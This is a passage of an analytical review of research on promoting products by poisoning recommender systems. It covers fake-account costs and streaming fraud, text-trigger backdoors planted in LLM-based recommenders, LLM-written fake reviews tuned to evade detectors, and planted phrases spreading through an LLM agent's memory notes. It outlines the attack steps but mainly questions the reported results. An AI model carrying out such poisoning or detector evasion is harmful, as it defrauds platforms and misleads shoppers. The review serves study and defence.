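| Amazon books | 5 | 0 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → 0.48 |
| Amazon books | 10 | 0 → 1.14 | 0 → 0.76 | 0 → 0.76 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 4 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.17 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.05 → 0.78 |
| Steam | 7 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.24 | 0 → 0.12 |
| Steam | 15 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.94 | 0 → 0.94 |
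| MovieLens | 1 | 5.82 → 6.20 | 5.57 → 5.99 | 7.04 → 7.25 |
| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36 → 6.51 | 5.78 → 6.20 | 6.41 → 6.72 |

For each dataset, the first row is for the 0.05 percent budget and the second is for 0.1 percent. These are percentages of the users the attacker could see, who were half of the total. Mao and colleagues trained the victim models on all users, so five fake accounts in the books data were about 0.02 percent of users.

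The results depend on very few people. Every figure for books is a multiple of 1/1,050, which suggests that the audience had 1,050 members. In that case, five fake accounts reached four people on WRMF, one on ItemAE and five on Mult-VAE. On MovieLens, the scores without any attack differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points between the two sets of runs, a difference about as large as the gain from a single fake account.

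Most targets were fairly popular items, between the 75th and 95th percentile. For books in the less popular half of the catalogue, ten fake accounts raised exposure to between 0.07 and 0.15 percent of a randomly chosen audience. Recommending twenty random books to each user would show the target to about 0.10 percent of them.

The attack worked far less well on a random audience, which has no shared taste for a trigger to appeal to. The main results for books come from a cluster of readers with similar histories. When Mao and colleagues instead targeted a random third of all users, the result for five accounts on WRMF fell from 0.38 to 0.01 percent, or less than one person.

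In those tests, the earlier attack by Tang and colleagues achieved nothing on WRMF with five or ten accounts. It did much better when Mao and colleagues ran repeated tests on the same data and recommender, again with random audiences. With ten accounts, IndirectAD reached 0.74 percent and the earlier attack 0.31 percent. With five, they reached 0.19 and 0.15 percent, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage of a trigger is much clearer with ten accounts (0.1 percent) than with five (0.05 percent, the level in the paper's headline claim).

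Still, surprisingly few accounts were enough to have an effect. This is probably partly because the average book in this data has only eight interactions, so five forged purchases add a lot to its record. The average film on MovieLens has 233 ratings, and one more would hardly matter. For an obscure item, the ratio of fake accounts to real buyers may be more informative than their percentage of all users. If so, an attack on a large platform would need fewer fake accounts than the percentages suggest, although the item would also have to outrank more items.

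The choice of trigger also matters. With ten accounts on WRMF, the full method reached 1.14 percent, while a simpler rule that picks an item the audience ranks much higher than other users do reached 0.53 percent. Testing every book as a trigger took about three and a half hours, while testing only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95 percent of the effect.

Pairing the same two items in every fake account leaves a pattern that can help detect them. Mao and colleagues tested a detector that scores accounts by how often their items occur together across the platform. With ten fake accounts, it had an AUC of 0.72, meaning it ranked a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pairing the items in only 30 percent of the fake accounts lowered the AUC to 0.61 but also cut the target's exposure from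 0.74 to 0.40 percent.

### What fake accounts cost

At 0.05 percent, an attacker would still need 50,000 accounts on a platform with 100 million users. Sites usually confirm a new account by sending a code to a phone, and a grey market sells ways around this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, tracks the daily prices of these workarounds for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

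According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying a fake Amazon account cost 12 cents on average worldwide. The average across all platforms was 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buying one requires photo ID. Amazon and Steam were among the platforms with the largest stocks for sale. Many purchased verifications fail, though. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90 percent with another.

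At 12 cents each, PUDA's 805 accounts would cost about $97, and 50,000 accounts would cost $6,000. Two million would cost $240,000, or over a million dollars if only 21 percent worked. These sums cover only the phone check. Mao and colleagues note that platforms also limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register, and look for bots and unnatural timing. An attack that uses fewer accounts still faces these checks, but fewer accounts have to pass them.

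Forged interactions can cost far more than the accounts. If the recommender learns only from purchases and a typical product costs $10, the 7,100 interactions on the beauty data would cost $71,000, less whatever the seller gets back from sales of its own item. A recommender that learns from views is far cheaper to attack. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post.

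### How people use fake accounts in practice

Music streaming provides good evidence of large-scale forged interactions. The streaming service Deezer (2026) classed 8 percent of all its streams in 2025 as fraudulent. For fully AI-generated tracks, the share reached 85 percent in some months. These tracks made up at most 3 percent of streams, so even in the worst months they would account for only about a third of the fraud. The figures come from Deezer's own detection, and the company sells its tool for identifying AI music, but it also has data that outsiders lack.

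The supply of AI-generated tracks has kept growing. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Deezer excludes these tracks from its recommendations, so the fraud there cannot depend on the tracks being recommended. The fraud is profitable because streaming services divide royalties according to plays, including plays by fake accounts. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects.

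In March 2026, Michael Smith pleaded guilty in the United States to a streaming fraud that collected more than $8 million in royalties. The Record's *Man pleads guilty to $8 million AI-generated music scheme* describes thousands of fake accounts playing hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on Spotify, Apple Music and other services. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Musician pleads guilty to $8M AI streaming fraud*, reports 1,040 accounts and 661,440 plays a day, which may describe the operation at a single time. Each of those accounts averaged 636 plays a day, far more than an ordinary listener.

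Smith spread his accounts' plays across many tracks. Prosecutors said he created so many because the services would have noticed heavy streaming of one song (The Washington Times, 2026). If he had 200,000 tracks, each got about three plays a day. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, describes an industry-wide change from playing a few tracks constantly to playing millions of tracks a few thousand times each. A promotion attack has to concentrate its interactions on one or a few items, the pattern these fraudsters learned to avoid.

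The case shows that one operation can run about as many accounts as PUDA needs on the beauty data, and can do so for years. It does not show that anyone optimises fake histories to change what other people are recommended. Neither do the fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter that Mao and colleagues cite as a sign that their attack is practical.

Mao and colleagues mention two studies that tried promotion attacks on live sites. Xing and colleagues (2013) injected fake clicks on YouTube, Google and Amazon. The study by Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) is closer to the attacks described here, because it used optimisation to choose which items the fake visitors should view together and tested the results on sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. These sites have since had years to change their recommenders and defences.

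## What other attacks join item content to fake accounts?

A seller using PUDA rewrites the target's title and has fake accounts buy the item. Other attacks also combine altered content with forged interactions in the training data, but differ in whose content changes and who changes it. In one, the attacker adds the same odd word to several titles. In others, the fake accounts write reviews or upload pictures, so the attacker doesn't need a seller's right to edit the listing.

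### A secret word in the title

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned training data and follows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called a trigger. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) presents BadRec, an attack that plants a backdoor in an LLM-based recommender. Its trigger is a piece of text, whereas AlignPoison and IndirectAD use a popular item. The attack has four steps.

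1. The attacker adds the trigger to the titles of several items.
2. The attacker creates fake accounts and gives each one a history of random items, or a copy of a real user's history.
3. Each fake account then chooses an item whose title contains the trigger.
4. The platform trains its model on the real and fake examples together.

The fake histories have little in common except the last choice, so the model learns that people choose items with the trigger whatever their tastes. A seller can later add the trigger to another item without creating more accounts. PUDA, by contrast, promotes only the items its fake accounts were built around.

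The main target was LLaRA, a recommender whose prompt describes each item by its title and a vector from a conventional recommender. The model chooses one item from a list of candidates in the prompt. In an example from Ning and colleagues, a user has watched "Titanic", "Roman Holiday" and "Gone with the Wind", and the candidates include "Waterloo Bridge" and "Braveheart". The model normally picks "Waterloo Bridge", but it picks "Braveheart" when that film carries the trigger.

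Poisoned examples made up 1 percent of the training data. The researchers tried a character code, the word "Ethereal" and a short poetic sentence as triggers, placing each at the end of the title or at a random position. For each test, they added the trigger to a random item from the candidate list. The table gives the range of results, in percent, over the six combinations of trigger and position.

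| Data | Normal accuracy, clean model | Normal accuracy, poisoned model | Triggered item chosen, clean model | Triggered item chosen, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 47.5 | 46.7–52.1 | 0.8–7.4 | 98.4–100 |
| MovieLens | 41.1 | 43.2–47.4 | 0–1.1 | 95.7–100 |
| Steam | 40.5 | 42.9–47.4 | 1.2–3.0 | 99.4–99.7 |

The trigger alone has almost no effect, since the clean model rarely chose the item that carried it. Normal accuracy did not fall, and it rose in most tests. The rise probably means little on the first two datasets, where the fractions imply only about 122 and 95 test cases.

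BadRec's success rate of nearly 100 percent and PUDA's four users in 10,000 measure different things. BadRec's target is already on a short list of candidates, and the attack only has to make the model prefer it to the others. PUDA's target has to outrank the whole catalogue. A large shop cannot fit millions of titles into a prompt, so an earlier stage has to choose the candidates. That stage may not use titles at all, and even a perfect trigger would not help an obscure product that never reached the list.

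The trigger might also do little in the kind of recommender that PUDA attacked. That model generates a title from the user's history alone, so its input has no list of candidates that could contain the trigger. The fake accounts might still make it generate the trigger word more often, but Ning and colleagues did not test this. Their second victim model, TALLRec, predicts whether a user will like a given item, answering yes or no, so the prompt again includes the target. The researchers trained it on 16 examples, one of them poisoned, and the trigger turned nearly every "no" into a "yes".

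BadRec doesn't require queries or knowledge of the model's parameters, which would suit an outsider, but the paper describes an insider attack in which an engineer or data scientist at a company such as Amazon plants the backdoor and sells the trigger to merchants. Ning and colleagues also mention small companies that pay contractors to train their models, which would give the contractors the same opportunity.

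An insider can put the trigger on any title and write the poisoned examples directly, but an outsider can edit only their own titles and must rely on the platform to turn the fake histories into training examples. If the outsider sells only two or three products, the model might learn to favour those products instead of the trigger. The paper does not test how many different items need to carry the trigger.

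Shoppers can also see the trigger. "Ethereal" might pass unnoticed in the name of a perfume, but it would look strange after the title of a war film. P-Scanner, a defence from the same paper, looks for words that don't belong.

### Reviews that the recommender reads

Sellers control item titles, but some recommenders use customer reviews as item content. In DeepCoNN, a common design, one neural network processes all the reviews a user has written and another processes all the reviews of an item. The model then estimates how well the user and item match. On such a system, a fake account can change the content of any item, including a competitor's, by posting a review.

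*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* presents Agent4SR, an attack in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates each fake customer. The model first uses the target item's title and category to invent a person who would want it, with an age, a job, interests and reviewing habits. A second prompt has the model check that this person would like the item. The model then picks a varied group from many such characters.

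Each character gives the target the top rating and a good review. It then browses whatever the site displays, picks items that suit its tastes, and rates and reviews them with its earlier activity in mind. The language model rewrites these other reviews to mention traits that the item shares with the target. In the paper's example, the target is a large computer screen and the character reviews a game controller. The first draft praises the controller's feel and portability. The final version also calls it one of the best "peripheral devices" and "deeply immersive", phrases that also suit the screen. This is meant to make the system connect an interest in the controller with an interest in the screen.

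This attack requires only public item information and whatever the site shows to an ordinary account, not other customers' histories or feedback on how the target is doing. But it allows more fake accounts than PUDA, up to 5 percent of the number of real users compared with 2 percent.

To test what the reviews add, the researchers removed them. The next table shows the percentage of users with the target item in their top ten on Amazon books, averaged over ten targets. Both victim models use reviews and item IDs, but one merges them early in its calculation and the other late.

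| Attack | Early merging | Late merging |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Ratings and ordinary reviews | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Ratings and reviews with the target's traits | 1.12 | 0.63 |

The full reviews raised exposure by more than half on the first victim, and nearly all of that gain came from mentioning the target's traits. With 3,441 users, the gain is about 14 people, and on the second victim it is about two. The system takes a review with each rating, so for the ratings-only version the researchers substituted random numbers that resembled the vectors of real reviews. This noise might have weakened the attack, in which case the table overstates what reviews add.

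Results on the other datasets were close to chance. In the car-products data, ten random recommendations per user would show a given item to 0.32 percent of users, and the full attack reached 0.32 and 0.31 percent on the two victims. For pet supplies, chance is 1.9 percent, and the attack reached 2.7 and 2.1 percent. The same attack did far better against recommenders that don't use reviews. One, a form of matrix factorization, showed the target book to 18.9 percent of users. The systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that using reviews protects a recommender.

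### Copying the style of real reviews

In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with much more data. An attacker using their method, RAGAN, has all or half of the platform's ratings and reviews, and the items' public titles, descriptions and pictures, but does not know how the recommender works.

RAGAN starts from the histories of real customers who bought items similar to the target. A neural network generates new ratings from these histories. The attack then gives the target the top rating and writes a review to go with each rating.

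1. It finds items that look like the one under review by comparing their pictures.
2. From the real reviews of those items, it keeps those that gave the same rating.
3. It prefers reviews that closely match the product description, since these contain more detail, and takes three by different customers as examples.
4. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes a new review from the examples, in a randomly chosen style. It might write as a bargain hunter, a parent or an expert.

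RAGAN uses two more models to adjust the fake profiles. One is a surrogate recommender that takes reviews as input and estimates how much the profiles would promote the target. The other is a detector that classifies profiles as fake or real. RAGAN gives equal weight to promoting the target and evading the detector.

The resulting reviews are detailed and often include made-up personal experience. In one, the supposed customer writes that a guitar tuner's display is easy to read on dim stages and adds, "I've tested it!" In another, the supposed customer finds it hard at their age to get a guitar out of its case. Shoppers have no way to check stories like these, though they can check a false product size against the packaging.

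The next table gives HR@10 in percent on the Amazon musical instruments dataset, with fake accounts equal to 3 percent of users. R-Trojan, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, uses the older model GPT-2 to write reviews. NCF is a recommender related to matrix factorization that uses a neural network.

| Victim | Reads reviews? | Best ratings-only attack | R-Trojan | RAGAN without example reviews | RAGAN |
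|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | No | 48.0 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| NCF | No | 27.1 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 42.1 |
| LightGCN | No | 15.1 | 18.6 | 19.7 | 25.7 |
| DeepCoNN | Yes | not tested | 39.9 | 40.6 | 56.2 |

Yang and colleagues attribute RAGAN's lead over ratings-only attacks to reviews. But the first three recommenders do not use reviews, so the text cannot have affected them directly, and RAGAN must have beaten the other attacks there by choosing better ratings. Reviews may have helped it choose those ratings, because the surrogate uses them to evaluate profiles, but the attacks also differ in how they produce ratings.

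DeepCoNN does read reviews, but Yang and colleagues did not test RAGAN without its reviews, or any other ratings-only attack, on this victim. Their tests therefore do not measure how much reviews add to ratings alone. The closest evidence is that giving the language model real reviews as examples raised the result from 40.6 to 56.2 percent on musical instruments, and from 22.7 to 26.0 percent on data from Yelp. Good reviews therefore seem to work better than mediocre ones, though the size of the improvement differs greatly between the two datasets.

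Even with a budget of 0.5 percent, or seven accounts, RAGAN's target reached 33.2 percent of DeepCoNN users. The dataset is small, with 1,429 users and 900 products, and the average product has only 11 reviews, so seven more can matter a lot. The percentages for musical instruments all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 1,378, which suggests that Yang and colleagues promoted a single product. If the other 51 users had already reviewed it, it was one of the more popular products, and the result may not hold for obscure ones.

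Halving the attacker's data weakened RAGAN surprisingly little, and it still reached 52.1 percent on DeepCoNN. But half of a shop's records is still a lot for an outsider to collect, and far more than Agent4SR needs.

### Matching the words to the picture

Some recommenders use both an item's text and its picture, which makes either one harder to exploit alone. If a seller of sandals rewrites the description to resemble those of bestselling hiking boots, the picture still shows sandals and keeps the system's overall representation of the item close to those of other sandals.

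A simplified calculation shows why editing both the text and the picture could help. If the system averaged a text vector and a picture vector, a text edit that moved the text vector 0.4 towards the bestsellers would move the item by 0.2. A picture edit of the same size in the same direction would bring the total to 0.4, while one in the opposite direction would cancel the text edit. Real systems use attention, which learns how strongly each word should affect the interpretation of each part of the picture, and vice versa, so agreement between the text and the picture can have an even larger effect.

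*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) builds an attack on this idea. It is carried out by "compromised users", which the paper formally defines as existing users of the platform. They upload text and pictures, such as reviews with photographs, and the platform trains on these uploads as part of the target's content, so the attacker does not need to change the seller's listing.

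Guan and colleagues assume grey-box access, in which the attacker knows which public networks the recommender builds on, here CLIP for pictures and T5 for text. The attacker can use copies of those networks to estimate how the system combines words and pictures.

1. The attacker collects bestsellers in the target's category and averages their combined text-and-picture vectors. This average, z\*, is the destination.
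2. An attention map from the public networks shows which words and which patches of the picture have the most influence on each other.
3. The attacker tries small changes to those patches and keeps the one that brings the item closest to z\*.
4. The attacker then tries replacing the influential words, given the new picture, and rejects any replacement that reads badly or no longer fits the picture.
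5. The attacker recalculates the attention map and repeats the two edits until the item is close enough to z\* or a limit on rounds runs out.

The quantity to minimise is

1 − cos( φ(t, v), z\* )

where t is the edited text, v is the edited picture and φ turns the pair into one vector. Alternating the edits is what matches them, because each new word has to suit the picture as it currently stands.

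The main model attacked was VIP5, which puts the text and picture features of a user's past items into a prompt and generates a recommendation. The target items came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue, and the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of users, or 39 users in the clothing data. Without an attack, no user had the target item in their top 20. The table shows the percentage of users who had it in their top 20 under attack, when the prompt included examples. Results without examples were similar.

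| Products | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Best competing attack, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 11.6 | 26.0 | 71.7 | 13.3 |
| Sports | 8.5 | 17.5 | 58.4 | 16.5 |
| Toys | 40.7 | 62.3 | 86.7 | 32.0 |

The insider and expert attacks by Liu and Larson, which alter only the picture, were the best competitors on sports goods and toys. Ordinary accuracy (HR@20) hardly changed on clothing, going from 34.2 to 33.8 percent, but fell from 34.6 to 32.0 percent on toys.

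To test the value of matching, Guan and colleagues also edited the clothing text and pictures separately. The target item then appeared in the top 20 for 56.2 percent of users and in the top five for 7.2 percent, compared with 71.7 and 11.6 percent for matched edits. Matching helped considerably, but separate edits were still effective.

The paper's explanation for why matching works is less certain. Guan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which the text and the picture moved, which can be at most 1. It was 0.046 for clothing, 0.084 for sports goods and 0.0003 for toys. All three scores are close to zero, and the lowest is for toys, the dataset where the attack did best. The two edits may still work together inside the recommender in a way this measure misses, but the scores give little support to the idea that they push in the same direction.

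The exposure figures also depend on how many items the recommender ranks, which the paper does not state. The clothing recommender's ordinary HR@20 of 34 percent would be remarkably high if it ranked all 23,033 items in the catalogue, but unexceptional if it ranked about 100. If each user's list had 100 items including the target, a random ranking would put the target in the top 20 for 20 percent of users. An attack that reached 72 percent would still be strong, but like BadRec, it would have started with the target already on the list.

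The published method may also not work with real pictures, because it changes the numerical features of picture patches, and the experiments use features that CLIP had already extracted. A real attacker would have to upload a picture that produces the changed features, and those features would have to survive the kind of processing that removed nearly all of a pixel attack's effect in the short-video test by Wang, Cao and colleagues.

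The attack weakens when the attacker wants to promote several products. With the same 39 accounts, exposure in the top 20 on clothing fell from 71.7 percent for one target to 29.0 percent for three and 13.0 percent for five. The attack was also less effective on clothing against a larger version of the language model, with exposure of 48.5 percent in the top 20 and only 2.4 percent in the top five. Increasing the number of accounts from about 20 to about 276 raised the share of users with the target in their top five from roughly 3 percent to 85 percent.

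Guan and colleagues also tried the attack on DiffMM, a recommender that uses text and pictures but belongs to a different family. The attack reached the top 20 for 63 to 90 percent of users. Shadowcast, an older attack that does not coordinate its edits in this way, reached 55 percent on clothing, compared with 63 percent for the newer attack, and 16 percent on toys, compared with 90 percent.

### Fake accounts with ages and occupations

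Some recommenders also use facts about the customer, such as age, gender and occupation. A fake account that leaves these blank, or fills them in carelessly, may stand out or have less influence. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) therefore create accounts whose ratings match their stated attributes.

Unlike the others, this method changes no item content, including the target's title, picture and reviews. The attributes describe the fake customers, so in this report's terms it is an accounts-only attack with more detailed accounts, although the phrase "side features" can make it sound like a combined attack.

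The attacker copies sets of attributes from real users, and a neural network generates ratings to go with each set. The attributes steer the network by stretching and shifting its intermediate values, h:

h′ = h + α ( γ(c) · h + β(c) )

Here c is a summary of the attributes, γ and β are learned functions that set the size of the stretch and the shift respectively, and α sets how strongly both apply. A second network is trained to classify whether a set of ratings is real, given the attributes. It might learn, for instance, that a certain mix of film ratings is unusual for a student. The generator is trained to produce ratings that this network classifies as real.

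Wang and Du also assume grey-box access, in which the attacker can build a surrogate that handles user attributes much as the platform does. Their main test added 50 fake accounts (about 5 percent), each with up to 36 ratings, to MovieLens data with 943 users. They report detailed results for the most successful of five target films. The attack raised the share of users with that film in their top five from zero to between 52 and 57 percent. A version with an older type of generator, which also used attributes, reached 30 percent.

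The similarity between surrogate and victim seems to matter a lot. Wang and Du tested the attack on two variants of another recommender. It reached 13 percent of users in the variant that merges ratings and attributes before comparing the user with an item. It reached 0.5 percent in the variant where attributes also affect the score separately, which reduces the influence of the forged ratings. Even on these variants, the attack worked only at certain points in the generator's training, and Wang and Du call its performance unstable.

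These tests don't measure what the attributes contribute, because every version in the main comparison used them. Wang and Du did remove the attributes and inject the remaining ratings into recommenders that use only ratings, but the attack failed.

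## Does combining the two beat either one alone?

Rewriting an item's title is worthwhile for a seller who already runs fake accounts if more people see the item than with the accounts alone. Papers on combined attacks often suggest that the two methods amplify each other, so that their combined gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains. This is a stronger claim, because a combined attack can beat the better of the two methods and still fall well short of that sum.

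### A test with four arms

Checking both claims takes an experiment with four versions, or arms: no attack, edited features only, fake accounts only, and both together. The target item, the edit and the forged histories have to be the same throughout. The combination beats the better method if it gives the item more exposure than either single-method arm does. To compare it with the sum, calculate

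surplus = both − features only − accounts only + neither

The last term adds back the item's exposure without any attack, because subtracting both single-method arms removes it twice. Suppose 2 percent of users see an item without any attack, 5 percent after an edit, 6 percent with fake accounts and 8 percent with both. The combination beats the better single method by two points. But its gain of six points is one less than the sum of the separate gains, three and four, so the surplus is −1 point.

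A positive surplus can arise even when neither method helps the other. Suppose each method raises the target's score by 0.2 for every user, and the two together raise it by exactly 0.4. Whether a user sees the item depends on how far its score started below that of the tenth item on the user's list. The table shows two shops with five users each, none of whom see the item without an attack.

| Gaps to tenth place | Features only | Accounts only | Both | Surplus |
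|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5 | 1 user | 1 user | 4 users | +2 |
| 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 | 3 users | 3 users | 4 users | −2 |

In the upper row, neither method alone can reach the three users, but the two combined can. In the lower row, each method can reach the same three users by itself, so combining them adds little. The methods are the same in both shops, and only the gaps differ.

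A surplus in HR@10 therefore helps the seller, who wants viewers, but it does not prove that the edit and the accounts reinforce each other inside the model. Researchers would also have to compare the item's scores to find that out. An obscure item starts far below tenth place for most people, as in the upper row, so some surplus is likely even if the two methods' effects on its score simply add. If the item starts so far down that both methods together cannot lift it into the top ten, the surplus is zero.

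Small percentages raise a similar problem. Suppose an item is shown to one user in 10,000, each method alone doubles that exposure, and the two together quadruple it. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by one user in 10,000, even though each method doubles exposure whether or not the other is used.

### What PUDA's results can show

Zhao and colleagues promoted five of the least popular items in each dataset. They compared PUDA with four attacks that change titles by swapping words (TextFooler and BertAttack), adding typos (DeepWordBug) or adding punctuation (PuncAttack). They ran each of the four with edited titles alone, then added fake accounts with random histories. The table gives HR@50 in percent, and the arrows show how it changed when they added the accounts.

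| Attack | Beauty | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0843 |
| TextFooler | 0.0159 → 0.0238 | 0.0587 → 0.0563 | 0.1055 → 0.1160 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.0318 → 0.0450 | 0.0187 → 0.0375 | 0.1266 → 0.1300 |
| PuncAttack | 0.0238 → 0.0318 | 0.0657 → 0.0552 | 0.1265 → 0.1470 |
| BertAttack | 0.0199 → 0.0238 | 0.0375 → 0.0469 | 0.0949 → 0.1213 |
| PUDA (both) | 0.0927 | 0.0657 | 0.1635 |

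Adding random accounts to an edited title raised exposure in 10 of the 12 cases and lowered it in two, both on Goodreads. On beauty products, however, three of the four edits reduced exposure when used alone, and the fourth barely changed it. With the accounts added, only DeepWordBug clearly beat no attack at all, while TextFooler and BertAttack left the item with less exposure than no attack.

The table has no arm with fake accounts and the original titles, so it does not show whether either claim is true. For PuncAttack on Steam, exposure was 0.0843 percent without an attack, 0.1265 percent with edited titles, and 0.1470 percent with both edited titles and random fake accounts. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains only if the accounts alone would have produced exposure below 0.1048 percent, which is about six users more than with no attack.

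PUDA had a higher HR@50 than any of these combinations on all three datasets. With about 805 fake accounts, it raised HR@10 on beauty products from 0.0105 to 0.0405 percent. Applied to all 40,226 users, that is an increase from about four people to about 16. For HR@50, the number rose from about 13 people to 37 on the same data, and from about 25 to 49 on Steam.

On Goodreads, PUDA rewrote titles and added fake accounts with forged histories, but it did not put the targets in anyone's top ten. Its HR@50 was 0.0657 percent, or about four users. PuncAttack got the same HR@50 by adding punctuation to book titles, without any fake accounts.

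Even the better results are close to those of a random recommender. A list of 50 random items would include a given target for 0.092 percent of users on beauty products and 0.156 percent on Steam, almost exactly PUDA's scores. On Goodreads, which has a much smaller catalogue, the random figure is 1.23 percent, about 19 times PUDA's. The attack made very unpopular items about as visible as an average item on beauty products and Steam, but left them nearly invisible on Goodreads.

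The scores may also come from fewer users than the datasets contain. Most of the beauty scores are multiples of about 0.004 percent, or one in 25,000, which would fit a test with five targets and about 5,000 users. In that case, PUDA's HR@10 represents about ten appearances of a target item, compared with eight for DeepWordBug with random accounts and about three for no attack. A lead of ten to eight could easily be luck, and Zhao and colleagues average over three runs without reporting how much the runs differed. PUDA's lead in the top 50, at about 23 appearances to 11, is more convincing.

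Some of the NDCG scores cannot be right. On beauty products, PUDA's NDCG@10 (0.0408 percent) is higher than its HR@10, which is impossible. The NDCG@10 without an attack (0.0024 percent) is too low. An item in tenth place, the lowest that counts, contributes 0.289, so an HR@10 of 0.0105 percent requires an NDCG@10 of at least 0.0030 percent.

PUDA's NDCG score may be high because some lists contained two of the five targets, and HR counted the user once while NDCG counted both items. This would not explain the low score without an attack. If the other three scores in the no-attack row are correct, its NDCG@10 must lie between 0.0076 and 0.0098 percent. PUDA would then have raised NDCG@10 about four- or fivefold, not 17-fold as the printed numbers imply.

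### Do PUDA's charts supply the missing arms?

Some of the other experiments come close to testing this. In one, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of fake accounts, and they mention that the targets still reached some top 50 lists when there were none. On Goodreads, the targets never reached those lists under their original titles. If the remark covers that dataset, the test must have used the rewritten titles, so the result with no fake accounts shows the effect of PUDA's titles alone. Exposure rose from there as the number of accounts increased, so PUDA's combination seems to beat its titles alone.

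The experiment that added different kinds of forged history to TextFooler's and DeepWordBug's titles didn't test fake accounts alone either, because every version used edited titles. Zhao and colleagues report that these titles did worst on all three datasets without fake accounts. But in their main table, TextFooler's titles got slightly less exposure on Goodreads with random accounts than with none.

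The comparison of PUDA's prompt search with two other methods might include the missing test of forged histories without rewritten titles. The researchers trained the victim model on forged histories and measured how often it recommended the targets, but they do not say whether the targets had their original or rewritten titles. If the titles were original, comparing these results with the main ones would show what the rewriting adds.

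### A closer approach to the four-arm test

BadRec, the backdoor attack by Ning and colleagues, also lacks at least one of the four arms. *VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to having all four. It attacks a recommender in which a language model keeps written notes on each user's tastes and each item's appeal. After a purchase, the model compares its prediction with what the user chose, explains the difference, and rewrites the notes. Forged purchases can therefore affect later recommendations without any retraining, because those recommendations depend on the new notes.

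The attacker can edit the target's description but not its title, and works in three steps.

1. A language model reads the descriptions of ten popular items and summarises why people buy them.
2. It writes several new descriptions of the target, some of which use those reasons. The attacker chooses one that includes the reasons, stays close to the original and reads naturally.
3. Each fake account buys a series of popular items and then the target, with at most six purchases in all.

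To make each series look natural, a program gives every step from item i to item j a cost,

cost(i, j) = α · text distance + (1 − α) · behaviour distance

and looks for the cheapest route to the target. The text distance is small when the two items have similar descriptions. The behaviour distance is small when a language model judges that a real shopper might move from one to the other. A route might lead from a popular chair to a lumbar cushion and then to the target. With α at 0.9, similar text counts for most of the cost.

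There is good reason to expect the combined attack to have a larger effect than the sum of the two separate attacks. Each time a fake account buys the target item, the recommender has to write an explanation for the purchase, and it can draw on the item's description to do so. An attractive description gives it better reasons to include.

Hao and colleagues tested how such text spreads by planting four phrases in the notes of one artificial user, who took part in only the first of five rounds. By the fifth round, at least one phrase had appeared in the notes of 38 percent of 100 ordinary users, compared with 2 percent when nobody planted them. When the artificial user made the same purchases without the phrases, other people's recommendations barely changed, so the purchases mattered mainly because they spread the text. However, an outsider cannot write directly into anyone's notes, so a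 real attack would have to introduce its text through the product description.

For the attack itself, the researchers used 100 users per dataset, five fake accounts, and lists of 100 items for the recommender to rank. They tested the full attack, which combines designed accounts with the new description, as well as designed accounts with the original description and random accounts with the new description. They also tested a simple rival attack that uses random accounts with the original description. These four tests closely match the four arms, except that they use random accounts in place of no accounts. The table shows the percentage of users with the target in their top 20 and the surplus calculated from the four results.

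| Data and recommender | Original text, random accounts | Original text, designed accounts | New text, random accounts | New text, designed accounts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs, AgentCF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 13.1 | 37.4 | +24.3 |
| CDs, AgentSEQ | 7.1 | 7.1 | 20.2 | 46.5 | +26.3 |
| CDs, AgentRAG | 11.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 54.5 | +41.4 |
| Films, AgentCF | 12.0 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 | +11.0 |
| Films, AgentSEQ | 27.0 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | +30.0 |
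| Films, AgentRAG | 23.0 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 38.0 | +28.0 |

The three recommenders differ in what they look up before ranking. AgentCF uses the latest notes on the user and the items, AgentRAG also searches the user's older notes, and AgentSEQ also reads the notes on items the user bought before.

The surplus is positive in all six rows. On CDs, designing the fake accounts' histories had no effect with the original item description but added 24 to 40 points with the new one. This is the best evidence so far that editing an item can make fake purchases more effective.

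The film results are less impressive for a seller. On AgentSEQ the surplus is 30 points, but the full attack reached only three more users than random accounts with the original text. The surplus is large because the new description did badly with random accounts, reaching 4 percent of users. An attack can therefore have a large surplus over the sum and still be only slightly better than the better single method.

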